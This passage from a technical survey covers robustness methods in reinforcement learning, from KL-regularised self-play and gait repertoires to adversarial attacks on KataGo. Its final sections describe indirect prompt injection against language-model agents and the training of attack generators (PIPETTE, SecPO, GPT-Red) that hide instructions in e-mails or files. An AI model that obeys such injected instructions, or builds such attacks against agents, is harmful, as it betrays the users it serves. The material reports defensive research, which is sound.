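for choosing action *a*, and the opponent gains the same amount. On average, this charges each player for the KL divergence from the reference, with strength *η*. The players now settle at an equilibrium instead of cycling, but the penalty shifts this equilibrium towards the reference. The method therefore makes the result the new reference and repeats the process.

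The table shows how this works in rock-paper-scissors, starting from the uneven policy discussed earlier and with *η* at 0.2.

| Reference updates | Rock / paper / scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 / 25.0 / 25.0 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 35.0 / 36.6 / 28.4 | 0.066 |
| 2 | 32.0 / 34.9 / 33.0 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 32.9 / 33.3 / 33.8 | 0.005 |

With a fixed reference, training would stop at an exploitability of 0.066. Each move of the reference brings the policy closer to the even mix. Here, the KL penalty stabilises training, and the game determines how much randomness the final policy needs.

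DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each existing Stratego program it faced. It also won 42 of 50 ranked games against expert human players on the Gravon website. These results show strong play against these opponents but do not measure the agent's exploitability.

### When the reference is overconfident

A reference policy can be very certain about situations it knows nothing about. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found this in robots that learn from a small number of expert demonstrations. The usual reference is a neural network that gives a normal distribution over actions, with mean *μ*₀ and standard deviation *σ*₀. For a policy with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the KL penalty is *β* times

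log(*σ*₀/*σ*) + [*σ*² + (*μ* − *μ*₀)²] / (2*σ*₀²) − ½.

As with the nearly deterministic policies compared earlier, a small *σ*₀ makes any disagreement extremely costly.

This is reasonable only if the network is less certain where it has not seen an expert act, and training does nothing to ensure that, because it only rewards fitting the demonstrations. In a task where a robotic hand opens a door, the network's standard deviation was small near the demonstrations and fell almost to zero away from them. The penalty was therefore strongest where the reference was least reliable, and it produced huge, unstable updates that pulled the robot towards bad actions.

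Setting a minimum for *σ*₀ stops the penalty from growing without limit, but the reference still does not become less certain in unfamiliar states. Using a distribution that gives more probability to extreme actions only partly solved the problem. Rudner and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. The penalty then keeps the robot close to the expert in familiar states and gives it more freedom to learn from rewards in unfamiliar ones. Robots trained this way learned faster and performed better than those trained with earlier methods on a range of walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

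## Learning many solutions to the same task

An entropy bonus or a KL penalty may leave a policy with several ways of doing its task, but neither guarantees it. A more direct approach is to train a repertoire of different, competent behaviours and switch to another when one stops working. The agent does not need to have practised under the changed conditions. In the earlier example of two routes around a building, an agent that has learned both can go right when the left gate is locked, even if the gate was always open in training.

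### One policy with several behaviours

In *One Solution is Not All You Need*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train a repertoire of behaviours in a single environment. Their method, structured maximum entropy reinforcement learning (SMERL), stores all the behaviours in one network. The network receives the state and a latent variable *z*, which selects a behaviour and has five possible values in their main experiments. During training, they draw a value of *z* at random at the start of each episode and keep it fixed until the end.

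To make the behaviours differ, SMERL trains a second network, the discriminator, to guess *z* from the states the agent visits. In each state, the agent can earn a diversity reward of

log *q*(*z*|*s*) − log *p*(*z*),

where *q*(*z*|*s*) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct value, and *p*(*z*) is the probability of drawing that value, here 1/5. If the discriminator can do no better than chance, the reward is 0. If it is certain and correct, the reward is log 5, or about 1.61. The agent therefore gains by visiting different states for different values of *z*.

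This reward comes from DIAYN, a method for unsupervised skill discovery, which means learning distinct behaviours without any task reward. When Kumar and colleagues tested DIAYN, it only occasionally solved the task. SMERL always pays the task reward and adds the diversity reward, multiplied by a coefficient *α*, only if

*R*(*π*) ≥ *R*\* − *ε*,

where *R*(*π*) is the behaviour's total task reward, *R*\* is the best achievable total and *ε* is the permitted shortfall. The researchers estimated *R*\* by first training an ordinary SAC agent, and set *ε* to 10% of its score. A behaviour that falls below the threshold earns only the task reward until it improves.

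In a changed environment, the agent tries each of the five behaviours for one episode and keeps the one that scores highest, without further training.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on three simulated robots. HalfCheetah had to reach a goal, while Walker and Hopper had to run at a target speed. After training, the researchers put an obstacle in the way, briefly pushed one joint, or switched off some motors for up to 100 time steps. SMERL matched or beat SAC in these tests, even when SAC also had five behaviours to choose from. Adding the diversity reward without a threshold worked better than SMERL when Walker's motors failed, but was less consistent overall.

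The results for HalfCheetah's separate behaviours show how much switching between them can help. At each of 500 steps, the robot's score falls by its distance from the goal. It starts 3 units away, so standing still would score −1,500. For one trained network, the table compares the best of all five behaviours with the one that did best without a push.

| Force of the push | Best behaviour from training | Best of the five |
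|---|---|---|
| 0 | −72 | −72 |
| 100 | −84 | −84 |
| 300 | −424 | −223 |
| 500 | −670 | −284 |
| 700 | −914 | −770 |
| 900 | −1,283 | −1,238 |

Switching between behaviours helped most when the push was of intermediate force, since weak pushes did not require it and no behaviour coped with the strongest. When the same robot met an obstacle, the behaviour that was best in training remained the best at every height listed, so the other four gave no benefit.

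### Which changes the theory covers

Kumar and colleagues define a set of changed environments that SMERL should be able to handle. An environment belongs to the set if its best policy scores within *ε* of the best possible score in the training environment and produces the same movements in both environments. A locked gate on the left meets both conditions if the right route is only slightly longer, because the gate does not affect an agent that goes right. A failed motor can break the second condition, because it changes the movements of any policy that uses it.

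The researchers proved that the ideal SMERL solution contains the best policy for every environment in this set if *z* has at least as many values as there are near-optimal deterministic policies. But a task with 20 states and two equally good actions in each has 2²⁰ such policies, or more than a million, and five behaviours can cover only a small part of them.

A larger *ε* covers more environments in theory, but it also lets the agent earn the diversity reward with worse behaviours. The researchers tried setting *ε* to 10%, 20% and 30% of the SAC score on HalfCheetah, and 10% was the most robust.

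### An archive of walking gaits

Quality-diversity methods look for a large collection of solutions that are good and different from one another. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) introduced one such method, MAP-Elites, in *Robots that can adapt like animals* and used it to help a six-legged robot recover from damage. In each gait, 36 adjustable numbers controlled the timing and size of the leg movements. The behaviour descriptor was the fraction of time each foot touched the ground. Each foot had five possible values, so the archive had 5⁶, or 15,625, cells.

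MAP-Elites filled the archive in simulation as follows:

1. It generated 400 random gaits, measured how far each moved the robot in five seconds, and put each in the cell that matched its descriptor.
2. It picked a stored gait at random and made a copy, giving each of the 36 numbers a 5% chance of changing.
3. It simulated the copy and found its cell. If the cell was empty or held a slower gait, the copy took the place.
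4. It repeated the second and third steps until it had tried 40 million gaits, which took about two weeks on one computer.

The finished archive held around 13,000 gaits, about 83% of the possible number. Searching for all of them together is faster than filling one cell at a time, because a small change to a good gait of one type often produces a good gait of another type. *Towards semi-episodic learning for robot damage recovery* (2016) used eight features instead of six and produced about a million behaviours for a similar robot.

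### Finding a gait that still works

The archive records how fast each gait is on an undamaged robot, so many of its speeds are wrong once the robot is damaged. Testing all 13,000 gaits on the real robot would have taken 29 hours, at about 8 seconds each. Cully and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process to correct the predictions for similar gaits after each test. This is the type of statistical model used earlier to represent uncertainty about an expert's actions.

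After one test, ignoring measurement noise, the new prediction for any gait is

archive speed + *k* × (measured speed − archive speed of the tested gait),

where *k* is the similarity between the two gaits' descriptors. It is 1 for the tested gait itself and approaches 0 for very different ones. Suppose the robot tries a gait with an archive speed of 0.30 metres per second and manages only 0.05. A similar gait with an archive speed of 0.28 and a *k* of 0.6 now has a predicted speed of 0.13. A very different gait with an archive speed of 0.25 keeps its prediction, so the robot tries that next.

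The robot chooses the gait with the highest sum of predicted speed and a small bonus for uncertainty. It stops when a tested gait reaches at least 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait, or after 20 tests.

The researchers made eight archives and ran the search five times per archive in each of six conditions, for a total of 240 runs on the physical robot. The table compares the median speed (in metres per second) of the chosen gaits with that of a standard hand-designed gait.

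| Condition | Hand-designed gait | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

For the four kinds of damage, the search took a median of 8 tests and 66 seconds, and 90% of runs needed between 3 and 16 tests. Only 2 of the 240 runs reached the limit of 20.

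The hand-designed gait could not adapt, so beating it does not prove the archive was necessary. On a simulated robot with one leg removed, Cully and colleagues therefore also tested methods that searched the 36 numbers directly. Without the archive, the same kind of statistical search found no working gait. The choice of descriptor mattered less, since six features picked at random from a list of 63 worked about as well as foot contact.

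### Policies that repel one another

MAP-Elites stores thousands of solutions, which is expensive when each is a large neural network. RePPO, the method whose diversity scores appeared earlier, trains a much smaller population. Hedayatian and colleagues start from an objective that adds up the policies' scores and subtracts a penalty for each similar pair:

Σ *fᵢ* − Σ √(*fᵢfⱼ*) exp(−*dᵢⱼ*²/*ℓ*²),

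where *fᵢ* is a policy's score, *dᵢⱼ* is the distance between two behaviour descriptors, and *ℓ* sets how far apart policies must be before the penalty fades. The second sum counts each pair once. Two identical policies with a score of *f* have a combined value of 2*f* − *f* = *f*, so the copy adds nothing. If they behave very differently, their combined value is almost 2*f*.

The objective can reward worse performance when more policies coincide. Four identical policies form six pairs, so their total is 4*f* − 6*f* = −2*f*, which rises as *f* falls. Training simulated humanoids with the exact objective made performance collapse in every run, and the best policy scored 282 on average instead of 8,336. RePPO therefore always gives the task reward its full weight. It adds a limited reward for moving away from similar policies and recalculates this reward as the population changes.

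The table compares 32 policies trained this way with 32 trained independently. The averages and Vendi Scores leave out policies that scored less than 10% of the best score found on the task.

| Robot and training | Best score | Average score | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, independent | 10,185 | 9,125 | 1.04 |
| HalfCheetah, RePPO | 9,536 | 4,419 | 6.02 |
| Humanoid, independent | 8,601 | 6,744 | 1.28 |
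| Humanoid, RePPO | 8,190 | 6,130 | 6.38 |

RePPO made both populations far more varied. It reduced the best policy's performance only slightly, but sometimes reduced average performance a lot. On the humanoid, allowing a repulsion reward eight times as large reduced the best score to 6,817 without meaningfully increasing diversity.

Repulsion can also lead to a better strategy. In the Atari game Seaquest, independently trained agents all kept their submarines near the sea floor. RePPO pushed some into shallower water, and its best policies averaged 3,382 points, compared with 1,907 for the best independent ones. None of these comparisons required a population to recover from damage or another change, so they do not show how useful its alternative strategies would be in those situations.

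### Rewarding different ways to succeed

SMERL withholds the diversity reward from behaviours that score too low overall. *Many Ways to Succeed* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to each attempt. Its method, DRIVE, fine-tunes vision-language-action models, which control a robot using camera images and written instructions.

The robot attempts the same task several times from the same starting conditions. DRIVE compares what the model observed during each attempt, allowing for differences in speed so that a slower version of the same movement does not count as new. Each attempt's diversity is 1 minus its average similarity to the others. DRIVE rescales these values among the successful attempts, so that the least unusual success gets no bonus and the most unusual gets the full bonus. Failed attempts get nothing.

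In simulations with unfamiliar objects, scenes and starting positions, DRIVE achieved a higher average success rate than ordinary reinforcement learning on two models, with 53.4% against 48.1% for π₀ and 73.1% against 71.1% for π₀.₅. A simpler change, letting each training update raise an action's probability by more, achieved much of the same gain for π₀.₅, reaching 72.6%. A KL penalty reached 71.4%.

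They also trained a two-armed robot to press a bell and a stapler. With distracting objects, a new table background or different lighting, success rose from 64% to 75% over 300 trials per method. Under normal conditions it rose from 77% to 82%.

In one simulated benchmark, Li and colleagues tested whether DRIVE's gains came from rewarding diversity. DRIVE performed better overall than variants that gave every success the same bonus, shuffled the bonuses among successes, or also rewarded unusual failures. However, DRIVE produces a single policy and does not search through stored behaviours after a change, so its robustness may come from practising in more varied situations rather than from having a fallback.

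### Does the bonus preserve the best policy?

Li and colleagues argue that their bonus cannot change which policies are optimal. Their proof relies on potential-based reward shaping, which gives each state *s* a potential Φ(*s*) and pays *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) for moving from *s* to *s*′. Over an episode of *L* steps, the discounted payments cancel except for

*γ*ᴸΦ(*s*ₗ) − Φ(*s*₀),

where *s*₀ is the first state and *s*ₗ the last. If the final potential is always zero, every episode with the same start receives the same total, so the ranking of policies cannot change.

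In DRIVE, the final potential is the attempt's diversity score, which is not always zero. The score also depends on the other attempts in the group, while the theorem assumes that the potential depends only on the state. The bonus can therefore change which policy is best. Suppose success earns 1, the largest bonus is 0.1 and discounting is negligible. One way of grasping a cup always works, and another works 95% of the time. If the robot almost always uses the first grasp, a success with the second earns the full bonus. The second grasp's average reward is then 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045, compared with 1 for the first.

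A small bonus limits the possible loss of reliability. In this example, the second grasp has to work more than 91% of the time to be worth more than the first. The bonus may still improve training, as the experiments suggest, but a designer cannot rely on the theorem to rule out a loss of reliability.

### When policies differ too much to learn from one another

Variety has another cost when policies share their experience during training. Shitanda, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, study groups in which one leader learns from its own data and from that of five followers. The followers explore different behaviours, but the leader must correct for the fact that it would have acted differently. It weights each of their actions by

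*w* = leader's probability of the action / follower's probability of the action.

If the policies are very different, a few actions get most of the weight. The effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², measures how much usable data is left. For 100 samples, it is 100 if all the weights are equal, but about 4 if one weight is 99 times as large as each of the others.

Large differences also make learning less stable. PPO, the algorithm used here, limits the effect of weights far from 1, which biases the update. Shitanda and colleagues show that a small KL divergence between follower and leader keeps the weights close to 1 on average. Their method, Coupled Policy Optimization (CPO), therefore pulls the followers towards the leader while rewarding them for remaining distinguishable.

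On a task where a robotic hand turns an object, the effective sample size was 2.2% of the data with the earlier method, SAPG, which lets followers drift freely. With the KL constraint, it was between 76% and 94%, depending on the constraint's strength. CPO's final score was 13,762, compared with SAPG's 12,882. The relative gain was much larger with two robot arms, where the score rose from 5.1 to 35.3.

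The constraint gave no significant improvement on two other tasks, regrasping and throwing. On simple walking tasks, a method that trained more independent policies learned fastest. Excess variety harms learning because policies reuse each other's data, so the problem does not apply to a repertoire whose members learn separately. These experiments measured learning speed and final performance, not robustness after training.

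### When a repertoire helps

A repertoire helps only if at least one of its behaviours still works after the change. When Cully and colleagues' six-legged robot lost a leg, it could switch to gaits that had hardly used that leg. They also tested a robotic arm with eight joints, which had to drop a ball into a bin after 14 different kinds of damage. It succeeded in every run under 12 of them, but in only 60% and 80% of runs under the other two, because its archive lacked the movements it needed. An arm can often reach the same point in many ways, but this archive kept only one arrangement of the joints for each gripper position.

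A wider range of behaviours does not always give a damaged robot better fallbacks. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) presents URSA, a method that learns varied skills on a real robot and then searches them after damage. In one comparison, where a whole leg failed, URSA did worse than DOMiNiC, a method that requires every skill to be nearly optimal.

The agent must also work out which behaviour succeeds. The walking robot could measure its own speed with a camera, but SMERL needs the total reward in the changed environment, which may be hard to measure once the agent is deployed. A single test can also be misleading. If one behaviour succeeds 90% of the time and another 60%, trying each once and breaking ties at random picks the worse one 35% of the time. The agent also has to notice that there is a problem. In the walking experiments, the user chose how large a drop in performance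 should start the search.

Failed trials must also do little harm. Eight short walks are low-risk, but eight failed deliveries or surgical operations could do serious harm. *Nine Trials to Recover* (2026) sets a benchmark for recovery without a repertoire, in which soft robots with unfamiliar bodies and failed actuators get only nine trials each. It counts every failed trial, scores each body by the worse of two kinds of damage, and keeps the original gait as a fallback. Comparing a repertoire with a method that recovers without one would show whether the repertoire was worth building.

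Even one trial may be unsafe. Some damage made the walking robot flip over, and the search could only record a speed of zero. The archived arm movements avoided collisions between parts of an undamaged arm, but might not do so after a joint had broken. The search by Cully and colleagues slightly favours uncertain gaits because testing them provides more information. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) instead penalises uncertainty when choosing trials, but does not formally guarantee safety.

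Finally, the change has to last long enough for the search to be useful. A missing leg stays missing while the robot tries other gaits, but an opponent can learn to beat whichever behaviour the agent chooses.

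## Training against an adversary

A natural way to prepare an agent for an opponent that learns is to train it against one. In adversarial training, a second agent is rewarded when the first fails, and the first has to learn to succeed anyway.

### The minimax objective

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to simulated robots, which normally have no opponent. They reasoned that an error in a simulator acts like an extra force. A real floor with more friction than the simulated one, for example, has much the same effect as something pushing back against the robot's feet. Domain randomisation requires a list of the properties that might differ. The researchers thought no such list could be complete, but a policy that withstands every push would not need one.

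Their method, robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), trains a protagonist, which controls the robot, and an adversary, which pushes on certain points of its body. The adversary's reward is the protagonist's reward with the sign reversed. If *R*(*μ*, *ν*) is the protagonist's expected total reward when it uses policy *μ* and the adversary uses policy *ν*, training looks for

max over *μ* of [min over *ν* of *R*(*μ*, *ν*)].

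The inner part is what the protagonist earns against the worst adversary for its policy, and the outer part chooses the policy for which this is highest. Computing the answer exactly is infeasible for a robot with continuous movements, so RARL approaches it by alternating between the two agents:

1. It keeps the adversary's policy fixed, runs the robot with both agents acting, and updates the protagonist to raise *R*.
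2. It keeps the protagonist's policy fixed, collects new runs, and updates the adversary to lower *R*.
3. It repeats both steps, up to 500 times in the experiments.

The adversary has to keep learning because the protagonist could otherwise adapt to one pattern of pushes. The designer also limits the adversary's strength, because an adversary that is too strong makes learning unstable or the task impossible. This limit works rather like the fraction *ε* in EPOpt, since a stronger adversary makes training concentrate on worse outcomes.

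A trained adversary can find difficulties that random pushes would seldom produce. One task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. When the cart was moving fast and the pole was upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to keep it up. A push in the opposite direction would have let the cart slow down.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each task with the adversary and 50 without it. They then changed the robots' mass and the floor's friction, which had both stayed constant in training. The policies trained with an adversary scored higher under most combinations of mass and friction, and lost little or nothing under normal conditions. The best HalfCheetah policy trained with the adversary scored 5,444, compared with 5,093 for the best one trained without it. For Hopper, the best scores were 3,590 with the adversary and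 3,614 without it.

The researchers also trained new adversaries against finished policies, and the policies trained with RARL again held up better. However, the new adversaries were similar to the ones used in training.

### How training can stop too early

The alternating loop adjusts two neural networks in small steps, so it may settle at a local equilibrium, where no small change helps either player, rather than reach a Nash equilibrium.

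Suppose an adversary can push a walking robot at any height from 0, at the foot, to 10, at the head. With the robot's current policy, a push at height 2 lowers its score by 20 points, a push at 1 or 3 lowers it by 10, a push between 4 and 7 has no effect, and a push at 9 lowers it by 80. An adversary that starts at height 2 does less damage if it moves slightly up or down, so it stays there. If the robot already copes with that push as well as it can, it doesn't change either. Training stops with an apparent worst case of 20 points lost, but a new adversary that starts near the head will soon find the push that loses the robot 80.

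Starting several adversaries in different places makes this less likely, which is one argument for using a population of adversaries, as in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020). A designer can also test for the problem by training a new adversary after the defence is finished. The humanoid runner that Gleave and colleagues retrained failed this test, but it was not especially capable, and a much stronger agent might have fewer weaknesses.

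### Superhuman Go programs and the cyclic attack

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a program that learns by self-play, is far stronger than any human. It combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. Visits measure the amount of search, and 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play.

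In 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that beat KataGo in 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and in 72% when it used ten million. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by encouraging it to build a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's own, and then surrounding the ring. KataGo misjudges the danger and loses the whole ring. A person can avoid this by capturing the small group inside first.

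*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this weakness could be repaired. Go should be a favourable case because the program is already superhuman, an attacker can only make legal moves, and defending well does not conflict with playing well. The researchers tried three defences and trained new adversaries against each. The adversaries could query the victim's network to predict its replies, but could not read its weights.

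KataGo's developer had already begun the first defence, positional adversarial training. From December 2022, a small fraction of KataGo's self-play games, at first 0.08%, began from positions based on the cyclic attack. The second defence, iterated adversarial training, alternated between training a victim and training an adversary for nine rounds. The victim played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might misjudge large rings, whereas a vision transformer can relate distant points directly.

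The table shows how new attackers did against each defended program. The last column gives each attacker's training compute as a share of the victim's, including the compute used to train any earlier adversary the attacker started from.

| Defence | New attack | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
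| Positional, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Positional, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Positional, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Positional, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, "atari" | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
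| Nine rounds | Cyclic, "stall" | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The gift attack led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating the board prevented it from recapturing. This was the only attack that did not use a ring.

The attacker's share of compute is so high because the transformer had received much less training than KataGo. Most of the attacker's compute went into the original cyclic adversary. Adapting it to the transformer took 409 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor), compared with 563 to train the transformer. Even without adaptation, the original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. Convolution was therefore not the cause of the weakness. In separate work from 2024, a network combining convolution with a transformer resisted known cyclic positions better, but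 not completely.

### What nine rounds achieved

Iterated training made the victim harder to beat. The atari attacker's win rate fell from 81% when the victim used 512 visits to 4% when the victim used 4,096, and the stall attacker's fell from 91% to 5%. Neither attacker had trained against the intermediate victims. The ninth adversary, which had developed alongside those victims, remained dangerous at every search budget.

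The defence also had a cost. When both programs used 4,096 visits, the original, undefended KataGo won 66% of games against the final victim.

Victims generally beat all the earlier adversaries, and adversaries beat all the earlier victims, so the rounds did not cycle as self-play can in rock-paper-scissors. But the victim kept losing to new versions of the same attack. All nine adversaries attacked rings of stones, changing the size and position of the ring or the shape of the group inside, which hardly matters to a human player.

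Some rounds also gave a false impression of success. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against victims that used 16 visits or more, so those victims looked robust. But the ninth adversary later beat all of them, even when they used large amounts of search. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker adversaries probably settled on mediocre attacks, as in the example of the push at height 2. They also started an adversary from a copy of KataGo, and it made no progress in 50 million training steps. An attack may therefore fail because of how the attacker trained, even if the victim is not robust.

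### Why variety matters when fixed attacks are cheap to stop

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes much less compute than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, training the victims took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. In the fourth round, training the victim against the existing adversary took eight GPU-days, and finding a new attack took 1,195.

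KataGo later followed the same pattern. In February 2024, its developer added positions from the gift attack and a newer cyclic attack to the training data. By May, the gift attacker's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% at 512 visits, and the cyclic attacker's from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. The researchers then adapted an older cyclic adversary, which took 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of the compute used to train KataGo by then. This produced the attacker in the table that won 75% of games.

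Defending against an attack takes few resources, so a Go program might become fully robust after training against a large enough collection of attacks, but such a collection is hard to assemble. Tseng and colleagues therefore name diversity in training as one of two gaps in current methods. The other is generalisation, because a program that generalised about rings as well as people do would need only a few examples. Progress on either gap can partly make up for the other, since a program that learns less from each attack needs a greater variety of them.

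Ordinary self-play may have produced the original weakness through a lack of variety, because a program's only opponent is equally strong and chooses moves in the same way. If neither side ever attacks a ring, neither learns to defend one. This explanation is plausible but untested. The experiments also do not show how many attacks a program would have to train against to become robust. The nine adversaries were not very varied, since each started from its predecessor. But even the atari attacker, which started from an early network that did not use rings, ended up with another cyclic attack. There may be too many ways to exploit rings for a program to train against each one, in which case it would have to generalise better from the attacks it has seen.

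The researchers suggest developing attack algorithms that need less compute, using equilibrium-finding methods like the one behind DeepNash, or updating the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it. Their negative result applies only to the defences they tried.

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar problem in the video game StarCraft II, where simple retraining defended poorly against attacks carried out through neutral agents. A defence that treats training as a game between attacker and victim worked better, but failed when the attackers retrained with a different number of neutral agents.

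### Searching for varied failures in football

Training an opponent takes a lot of compute and tends to produce one attack at a time. Quality-diversity search, which filled the archive of walking gaits, can instead collect many different failures. The MADRID method, described in the thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), uses this search to find varied situations in simulated football where a trained team plays badly.

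MADRID changes the situation that the agents face directly, instead of training an opponent to bring it about. It doesn't need gradients from the agent's network and works with any kind of agent, which makes it much faster than the attacks on KataGo. The results can be used to choose what the agents should practise next. But MADRID may find bad positions that no opponent could force in a real match, so it measures exploitability less directly than a trained adversary does.

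### Varied attacks on language-model agents

Agents built on language models face a similar threat when they read e-mails, web pages or files that other people have written. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in this material to divert the agent from the user's task. The agent can't refuse to read all such material, because it may contain information the task requires.

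Developers look for these weaknesses by red-teaming, or attacking their own systems, and they increasingly train another model to write the attacks. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, observed that earlier methods usually produced attacks that were varied or successful, but rarely both. They separated the two problems by first generating a wide range of goals for the attacks, then training a model to achieve them.

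*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether successful attacks also make good training material. It used two existing attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against small language models. With Qwen3-4B as the target, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of 560 training tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. Yet the model trained on PISmith's attacks with reinforcement learning was easier to hijack than the one trained the same way on RL-Hammer's. In the worst of three kinds of unseen attack, it carried out the injected instruction in 47.5% of tests, compared with 27.5% for the RL-Hammer-trained model.

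The researchers blame mode collapse. Both generators have some incentive to vary their wording. RL-Hammer can reward attacks that share few words, but the generator can earn this reward by changing letter case or adding irrelevant text. PISmith uses an entropy bonus, which shrinks once attacks succeed often enough. Neither method rewards the generator for diverting the agent in a new way, so the defender may learn about only a few weaknesses from thousands of attacks.

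PIPETTE rewards new strategies instead. A language model describes in general terms how each successful attack works, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. A statistical method then reduces the descriptions to a small set of recurring strategies. For each new attack, another model judges how fully the known strategies explain it, on a scale *e* from 0 to 1. The attacker earns a diversity reward of

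success × (1 − *e*),

where success is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed. A successful rewording of an old attack, with an *e* of 0.9, earns 0.1. A successful new approach with an *e* of 0.2 earns 0.8. Failed attacks earn nothing, however original they are, which is also how DRIVE treats failed attempts by robots. PIPETTE regularly adds new strategies to the set but keeps the old ones, so the attacker cannot earn the reward again by returning to an earlier idea.

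The table gives the success rate of the worst unseen attack after training on each collection. Reinforcement learning rewards the agent for completing the user's task without following the injection. Imitation trains it to act as it would have without the injection.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
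| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PIPETTE's attacks gave the best result in every row, but each figure comes from only 40 test cases, so a difference of 2.5 percentage points is a single case. PIPETTE collected more attacks than either rival, which may explain part of its advantage. Quantity alone is unlikely to explain it, because PISmith's larger collections usually gave worse results than RL-Hammer's.

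### Robustness without refusing to work

An agent that stops whenever it reads something suspicious is hard to hijack but not very useful. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40.2% of ordinary tasks before training against attacks, but only 15.5% after imitation training with RL-Hammer's attacks. It completed 29.9% after imitation training with PIPETTE's attacks and 35.1% after reinforcement learning on the same attacks.

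He et al. avoided this loss by giving more detailed feedback. The developer knows where the injection is during training, so their method can compare how likely each word or part of a word in the agent's output is when the agent is told to ignore the injection and when it is told to obey it. The agent gets a higher reward for output that is more likely when it is told to ignore the injection. The method also trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's task. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B completed 41.2% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before any defence was added.

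The researchers also tested the full method on larger models. The table shows the success rate of their strongest test attack, which had up to 248 attempts at each task.

| Model | Before training | Earlier defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | none tested | 10.0% |

This test attack is itself a quality-diversity search. It keeps a grid of different attacks, as MAP-Elites does with gaits, and improves them according to how the agent responds. It needs hundreds of trials for each task, which is practical for a test but not for producing thousands of training examples, so PIPETTE uses reinforcement learning to generate attacks for training.

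The search adapted to each defended model, but it used a small language model to write the attacks and had no instructions specific to PIPETTE. A stronger attacker, or one trained against the finished agent as in the Go experiments, might succeed more often. On Qwen3.6-27B, robustness also reduced task completion during these attacks to 90%, down from 97.5%.

*SecPO* (2026) focuses more on making training attacks strong. It searches through as many as 240 attempts to generate each attack, and also changes the training objective. The most successful of three adaptive attacks worked 13.3% of the time against the resulting model, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign, a defence trained on weaker attacks. The model also resisted attacks hidden in images, which its training had not covered.

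Meta-SecAlign is also the earlier defence for Llama-3.1-8B in the table above, where the attack success rate was only 12.5%. The two evaluations used different attacks and may have used different sizes of model, so both figures could be right. But a low success rate means little unless we know how capable the attacker was and how many attempts it had.

### OpenAI's self-play attacker

The largest reported experiment of this kind trained OpenAI's GPT-Red, an attacking model, with about as much compute as some of the company's largest reinforcement-learning runs. GPT-Red trains by self-play against several defending models (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). In each round, the attacker gets a task, a defender and one place where it may write, such as the body of an e-mail. It tries out drafts on the defender and submits one. The attacker earns nothing if the draft breaks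 the rules, for instance by altering something a real attacker could not reach. It earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task.

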